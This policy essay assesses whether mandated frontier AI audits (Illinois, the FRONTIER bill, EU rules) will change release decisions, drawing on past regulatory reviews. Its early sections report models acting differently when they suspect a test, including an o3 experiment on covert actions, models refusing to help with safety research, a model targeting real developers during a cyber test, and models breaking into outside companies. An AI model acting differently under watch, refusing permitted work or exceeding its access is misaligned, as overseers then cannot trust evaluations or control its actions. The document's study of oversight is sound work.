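A frontier model may notice signs that a task is artificial and behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as a factory might run its filters on the day of an inspection. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A company's staff can also behave better when auditors are present, but a model, unlike an invoice, may itself react to being examined.

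Recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which cites the models' system cards. But a model that speculates about being tested can still behave as it otherwise would.

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to change that suspicion. Apollo Research describes such an experiment on o3, an older OpenAI model. When researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted reasoning of that kind in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary test of o3 would therefore have understated how often it acted covertly.

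Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it recognizes a test, because it can do so without writing about it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated test awareness 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for stated awareness.

Apollo concluded that evaluators need to see a model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, and to test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Apollo would benefit from better access, but the o3 experiment supports its argument, because nobody could have run that experiment just by sending the model questions and reading its answers.

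The alternative is to make tests more convincing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. Those two could also tell tests from real use when asked. The lack of confirmed sabotage is therefore somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be if those models could not tell the difference.

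Realistic tests also carry risks. In August, Claude Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during an AISI cybersecurity test, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Cutting a test off from the real world makes it safer, but may also make it easier for the model to recognize as a test.

A model's awareness of being tested has already kept one outside evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. According to the model's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model. More time might have helped, since experiments that can tell whether a model behaves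 well only because it is being tested are slow.

### What stays out of the record

Companies readily announce that they fixed a flaw an evaluator found. They have less reason to disclose that they went ahead despite a warning, and evaluators often can't disclose it themselves. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI answered that results from pre-release testing were confidential or needed its approval before publication. It also had the final say on what its system cards included. In June 2026, METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

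Published cases can overstate how often a company follows evaluators' advice. Suppose evaluators make 100 recommendations and the company follows 20. If the public hears about 15 of those 20 and 5 of the 80 it rejected, the company will seem to follow 75 percent of the advice it receives, when it actually follows 20 percent.

The public record can also understate how much evaluations change. A developer may fix a weakness before release without disclosing it, out of embarrassment or because describing it would help attackers. The record also leaves out changes made in anticipation of an evaluation, such as improvements that a developer makes to its monitoring because METR is about to inspect it. The public record can therefore show that evaluations sometimes change things, but not how often.

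The same selection applies to incidents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the FRONTIER bill. OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack on Hugging Face secret, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed it. The Anthropic case supports the argument better. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, but neither Anthropic nor any outside evaluator discovered this until Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement.

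The newer agreements make part of this selection visible. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. These rights mainly expose gaps in what the evaluators saw. To check whether OpenAI followed their advice, readers will also need a dated list of each recommendation and what the company did about it.

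## What the cases predict for mandated frontier evaluations

The record of voluntary evaluations is too short and too selective to show what a legal requirement would do. The older mandated reviews are a better basis for predicting how Illinois's audit, the FRONTIER bill and the EU's rules will work.

### The cases side by side

Facebook and Gujarat each appear twice in this table because the terms of the review changed.

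| Review | Timing | Criterion | Who chooses and pays | Re-checking | Consequence of a bad finding | Who can enforce | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental statements | Before approval, often after the agency picks a site | Legal duty to study harm, with no limit on harm | Agency usually writes its own | Courts, if someone sues | Possible delay | Anyone with standing | Many designs, few basic decisions |
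| Sarbanes-Oxley control audits | Yearly | Outside standard | Company | Regulator inspects some audits | Public adverse opinion | SEC and audit regulator | More cautious earnings, some repairs, few early warnings |
| US privacy assessments | Meant to come before a system is built, often late | White House list of topics | Agency writes its own | Occasional government audits | Usually none | White House budget office; outsiders rarely have standing | Some designs at one program |
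| Facebook, 2012 order | Every two years, looking back | Mostly Facebook's own program | Facebook, with FTC veto | None | None specified | FTC | No known decision |
| Facebook, 2020 order | Regular, looking back | Program partly set by the order | Facebook, with government veto | FTC can demand the assessor's files | FTC can act on it | FTC and Justice Department | Gaps reported, repairs unclear |
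| New York bias audits | Within a year before use | Fixed formula, no pass mark | Employer or vendor | Almost none | None under the audit law | City agency | No measured change in hiring |
| Gujarat, old scheme | Three times a year at running plants | Legal pollution limits | Plant | None | Possible closure | State board | Mostly false readings |
| Gujarat, experiment | Same | Same | Random assignment, central fund | Random 20 percent | Same | Same | Honest readings, less pollution at the dirtiest plants |

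Decisions changed most clearly where somebody outside the organization could impose consequences for a bad finding and could also learn the truth. Opponents of a dam could read the agency's statement and ask a judge to delay the project. Gujarat's board could close a plant, and under the new arrangement it received accurate readings.

Neither condition was enough alone. The FTC could punish Facebook, and eventually did, but PwC's clean reports had given it no reason to. When Gujarat doubled its inspections, officials learned about many more violations but mostly took no further action, and pollution hardly fell.

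A standard that the organization could not rewrite, such as a pollution limit, also helped. So did a specialist inside the organization who could object before the design was final, as the Army Corps's biologists and Homeland Security's privacy officers could.

Several cases fit this list badly. Federal agencies write their own environmental statements and face no limit on the harm they may do, yet they have often changed their projects. An independent reviewer seems to matter less if opponents can read the review and act on it. The State Department redesigned its passport after a very poor privacy assessment, because a separate law required it to invite public comments.

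Gujarat's auditors could still make a difference at plants that were already running, because operators decide every day how well to treat their wastewater. By contrast, an agency can't move a finished dam. Frontier developers make both reversible and irreversible decisions. A company can add a filter to a model it already sells, but it can't take back model weights it has published for download.

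The list was also drawn up after the results were known, which weakens any explanation. Research on other kinds of regulation offers a partial test.

### Laws that make companies plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, study laws that require a company to analyze its own risks and write its own plan for controlling them. Governments use such laws where they can't easily measure the result or prescribe one solution for every company. A law that requires a frontier AI framework is one of these laws. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, compare this approach to the planning that federal environmental law requires of agencies.

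Coglianese and Lazer model the company's choice in two stages. The company first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, *C*. Only after planning does it learn *M*, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, so at the first stage it has to rely on the expected value, *E(M)*. There are four possibilities:

- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the company will plan and follow through without any law.
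- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the government only has to make the company plan.
- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* but *M* turns out negative, the company will plan voluntarily but has to be made to follow through.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the government has to enforce both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

A Massachusetts law relies on the second possibility. It requires factories to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. These were probably the projects that saved money. Many nearby states without such a law also reduced toxic emissions faster than the national average.

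Some fixes are cheap for frontier developers and others are expensive. A flaw that lets attackers take over a customer's session is bad for business, so a developer gains by fixing it once it is reported. Holding back a finished AI system for two months to reduce a small risk to the public may cost the developer far more than it gains. The explanatory model therefore fits the record of voluntary evaluation, in which developers quickly repaired flaws but outsiders rarely delayed a release.

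Enforcing the second stage can also discourage the first. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that a study will save it $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will uncover a hazard that regulators will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the study is worth minus $100,000, and the company would rather not do it. A developer could avoid a test for dangerous capabilities for the same reason, so a law that penalizes bad results also has to require the test.

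Food safety is a harder case for a skeptic. In the late 1990s, US regulators began requiring meat and fish processors to identify where contamination could enter (a hazard analysis), set a limit at each point and monitor it. Government inspectors were present at every meat plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plant's plan, so they could check only whether the plant followed it. When the Agriculture Department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44, and at 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete.

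Yet Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes. If the rules caused even part of the decline, they made meat safer despite incomplete plans, much as projects improved despite poor environmental statements. But the department also tested meat against fixed limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so plants had to pass laboratory tests as well as checklist inspections.

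Companies with bad records may benefit least from this approach. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that organizations with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash likewise expect management-based strategies to produce some positive results, but not reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

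This research supports the first two conditions from the table. A required plan can change what a company does, especially when the change also suits it. When the change doesn't suit the company, somebody has to be able to judge the plan and enforce it.

### Why the audits may mostly record decisions

Applied to Illinois, the cases suggest the following argument:

1. The auditor judges the developer mainly against a framework that the developer wrote and can change.
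2. The auditor reports once a year, while developers release new models every few months.
3. No finding by the auditor can stop or delay a release.
4. The audit will therefore mostly record decisions about releases instead of changing them.

The same argument applies to the FRONTIER bill's compliance audit, but only partly to its assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs).

**The developer's own framework.** Supporters of the law can reply that checking a company against its promises is a real advance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, presents it as a move from transparency to verification, since the public no longer has to rely only on developers' accounts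 of themselves. The auditor also assesses internal controls and checks compliance with some duties that the developer can't rewrite.

All of this would help to catch a developer that ignores its framework. It would do little about a developer that follows a weak one, and enforcement could make frameworks weaker. Under the FRONTIER bill, a company that breaks its own framework could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. That gives its lawyers a reason to replace a promise to "test for cyberattack capabilities every three months" with a promise to "test at appropriate intervals," which carries little risk of a fine.

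**The yearly report.** A year may be a sensible interval for reviewing procedures, which change more slowly than models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends examining governance and release procedures once or twice a year, with separate reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A company uses the same procedures for many releases, so a late finding about one model can improve the next.

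This objection is partly right. If an auditor reports in November that the head of safety had only an hour to read the test results before a release in March, the company can give her a week next time. But if the auditor reports that the March model's filters don't block questions about biological weapons, customers have already been using that model for eight months. The premise is therefore much stronger for problems with a particular model than for problems with procedures.

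**Evaluations might influence a release even without power over it.** Environmental impact statements don't bind agencies either, but agencies still changed their projects. A developer might also fear losing customers if a published evaluation found that it had broken its safety promises.

The environmental agencies, however, were responding to opponents who could take them to court and delay a project for years. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and the fines are small for companies of this size. Publicity might have more effect, but investors have paid little attention to bad reports on financial controls, and a developer can redact much of its audit. A public dispute over catastrophic risk would probably attract more attention than an accounting weakness, though nobody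 has tested this yet.

### Effects outside the audit report

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only what happens after an auditor reports. In the invented example of 100 construction projects, most of the changes came before the review. Frontier developers will also prepare for their audits. A company that knows an auditor will ask who approved each release may give that person more authority or only improve the approval form.

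The audit will also create records that other people can use. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The report must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements and name the people who did the audit. An employee who thinks the company misled its auditor would know which statements to dispute, and a lawyer investigating an accident could ask for a dated account of what the company had been told. The law exempts the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, but that exemption doesn't by itself keep them out of a lawsuit.

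These records could also make companies more cautious about what they write down, since companies that admitted weak financial controls faced more lawsuits after a restatement. A developer's lawyers may therefore want the auditor to give serious criticism by phone.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage for regulators. US rules on chemical accidents covered more than 15,000 facilities under one program and 25,000 under another, far too many for officials to know well. A few competent officials could read every frontier framework and every audit report, and remember what each company promised last year.

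But the same small number makes it hard to keep auditors independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. An auditor whose only work was for four equal clients in this industry would get 25 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also work for other industries.

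Frontier evaluators can also measure some things directly. A tester who gets a model to break into a mock network doesn't have to trust the developer's files, just as an engineer who samples a plant's wastewater doesn't have to trust the plant's. This is the best reason to expect frontier audits to do better than Facebook's privacy assessments. However, models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and a measurement doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Illinois doesn't require its auditor to test anything. It guarantees the auditor access to all reasonably necessary "materials", while the federal bill's compliance auditor would also have access to personnel and systems.

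These points narrow the prediction but do not overturn it. The Illinois audit will probably improve procedures and records, mostly at developers that already intended to follow their frameworks. It will seldom change whether or when a company releases a particular model, or with what safeguards.

### Five steps from a problem to a decision

A review with no obvious defect can still change few decisions. For a serious problem to change a decision at review, somebody has to look for it, find it, report it, deliver the report in time and get the company to act. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the previous steps had succeeded, all five would succeed only about 17 percent of the time.

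| Step | Problems remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Someone looks for the problem | 70 |
| The reviewer finds it | 49 |
| The reviewer reports it | 34 |
| The report arrives in time | 24 |
| The company acts | 17 |

The chance that a problem gets through all five steps is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Making any one step certain would raise the chance to 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This is a real gain, but about three-quarters of problems would still not get through. Raising all five steps from 70 to 80 percent would help more, bringing the chance to about 33 percent. If reports on a model never arrive before its release, they cannot affect the release decision, however good the auditors are.

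The 70 percent figures are invented, and real ones would vary by company and by problem. The steps also affect one another. Suppose a new law forces companies to act on every reported problem, and they respond by looking for only 40 percent of problems instead of 70. The total would then be 0.4 × 0.7³ × 1, or about 14 percent, which is worse than before the law. Coglianese and Lazer's example of the company that would rather not do the study illustrates this danger.

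The sum also leaves out changes a company makes before the review, later uses of the records, and problems a reviewer misses one year and finds the next. It counts a minor problem the same as a catastrophic one, and it omits false alarms, which can delay a safe and useful model.

### Rating the new reviews

This table rates the new reviews on the conditions from the earlier cases. The two FRONTIER columns follow the July text of the bill.

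| Condition | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER IVO assessment | EU regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weak: yearly | Weak: yearly | Partial: at least every six months, but releases need not wait | Partial: tests come before release, but officials may read the report afterward |
| Criterion | Partial: own framework plus some fixed duties | Weak: own framework | Strong but vague: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Partial: provider sets its own criteria and must justify them |
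| Choice of reviewer | Weak: developer chooses and pays | Weak: developer chooses and pays | Partial: developer chooses among licensed bodies | Partial: provider chooses, but the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Re-checking | Weak: none required | Weak: none required | Partial: government can order it | Strong: Commission can test the model |
| Consequence | Weak: fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Partial: fines of up to $1 million a day | Partial: emergency order if danger is imminent | Strong: restriction, recall or large fines |
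| Enforcement | Partial: state attorney general only | Partial: federal and participating state attorneys general | Partial: the same officials and the commerce secretary | Partial: Commission, with a small staff |

The EU regime rates highest because the Commission can check a provider's claims and act on what it finds, the two conditions that mattered most in the older cases. That rating depends on powers the Commission has barely begun to use, and on whether the law applies to models still in testing.

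The IVO assessment comes second because an IVO could object to a weak framework. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access, so officials would know if a company had withheld something.

The choice of reviewer is the most disputed rating. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that competition will keep IVOs rigorous, since each would build a track record and could lose its license for biased or shoddy work. It adds that no developer would want an IVO that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. The threat of losing a license is a serious incentive if officials find out about shoddy work. But a thorough IVO may well be slower and more expensive than a lenient one, as honest auditors would have been in Gujarat.

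### Remedies and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. They call their cost estimates loose and highly uncertain. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in more auditing.

| Level | Typical length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
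| 1 | A few weeks | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, ongoing | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
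| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and ask staff how they actually make decisions. These checks would help in the cases of the controller's signature and the approval given within an hour. The paper describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

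Security risks and a shortage of qualified people are bigger obstacles to level 2 than money. A company takes a security risk whenever it lets more outsiders see how its safeguards work. By comparison, $1 million is a minor expense for even the smallest developer that Illinois covers.

A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which could be that the safeguards are poor, but it doesn't make anyone act on that conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, counted among the first audits at level 1, came too late to affect the model's release.

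The levels also don't help if the audit examines the wrong subject. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company, which may use a riskier version internally or change the filters after the audit. They want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. This would stop a company from citing last year's audit as evidence about this year's model, but somebody would have to decide which of the company's constant updates are large enough to make a conclusion lapse.

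The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more broadly that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's bias audits, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Illinois's audit covers only catastrophic incidents, so an auditor might have no reason to mention a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time. Adding those harms would make the audit more useful to the public, but would also give a small group of auditors more work.

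Another remedy is a short outside review before each major release, which would help findings arrive in time. A full level 2 audit takes months, so this review could cover only what had changed since the last one, and it should exempt urgent security fixes. It would still sometimes delay a good product.

Random re-checks would make auditors more careful about what they report. If repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit costs a fifth as much, each re-check would cost about $200,000. A central fund that assigned and paid auditors would remove their need to please a client. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, but under the Illinois law developers still pay their auditors. As in financial auditing, the fund would probably have to assign auditors to a developer for several years, and they might grow too friendly with the developer's staff.

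The easiest remedy is a dated list of every recommendation, the company's response and the reason for any refusal. The FRONTIER bill would require something close to this for IVO assessments. The list would let regulators see when a company had not acted, though it would not force the company to act.

Adopting all of these remedies at once could backfire by filling everyone's time with forms. Based on the table of cases, the most worthwhile combination is an independent re-check and an official who can penalize the company when the re-check goes badly.

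### What to look for by 2029

The Illinois audits begin in 2028, so by the end of 2029 there may be one or two reports on each developer. The following signs would help distinguish a ritual from a working review.

| Where to look | Sign of ritual | Sign of real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Companies loosen thresholds when a model gets close to them, or make promises vaguer | Companies add specific promises that an auditor can test |
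| Successive audit reports | The same recommendations return unanswered | The next auditor confirms that the company made the changes |
| Release records | No date, safeguard or access limit changes after a finding | A dated finding comes before a delay, restriction or new safeguard |
| Choice of auditor | Companies drop auditors who criticize them | Critical auditors keep their clients |
| Repeated tests | Reported results cluster just below a threshold, and outside testers get higher ones | Outside testers get similar results |
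| Serious incidents | The controls that failed had passed an audit | Controls improved after an audit catch a problem early |

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A company may change auditors for good reasons, and a sound control can fail once. A series of clean reports would be very weak evidence, because either careful developers or lenient auditors could lead to them. Repeated tests would be the strongest evidence, as they were in Gujarat, but Illinois has not arranged for anyone to do them. The EU's AI Office could repeat the tests, since many of the same companies sell their models in Europe.

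By January 1, 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency must send the governor and legislature its first report on serious AI incidents, along with any changes it recommends to the law. The report will anonymize and combine the incident information, so readers won't be able to match an incident to the audit that came before it, although the agency and the attorney general will, at least where a company's redactions don't hide the control that failed.
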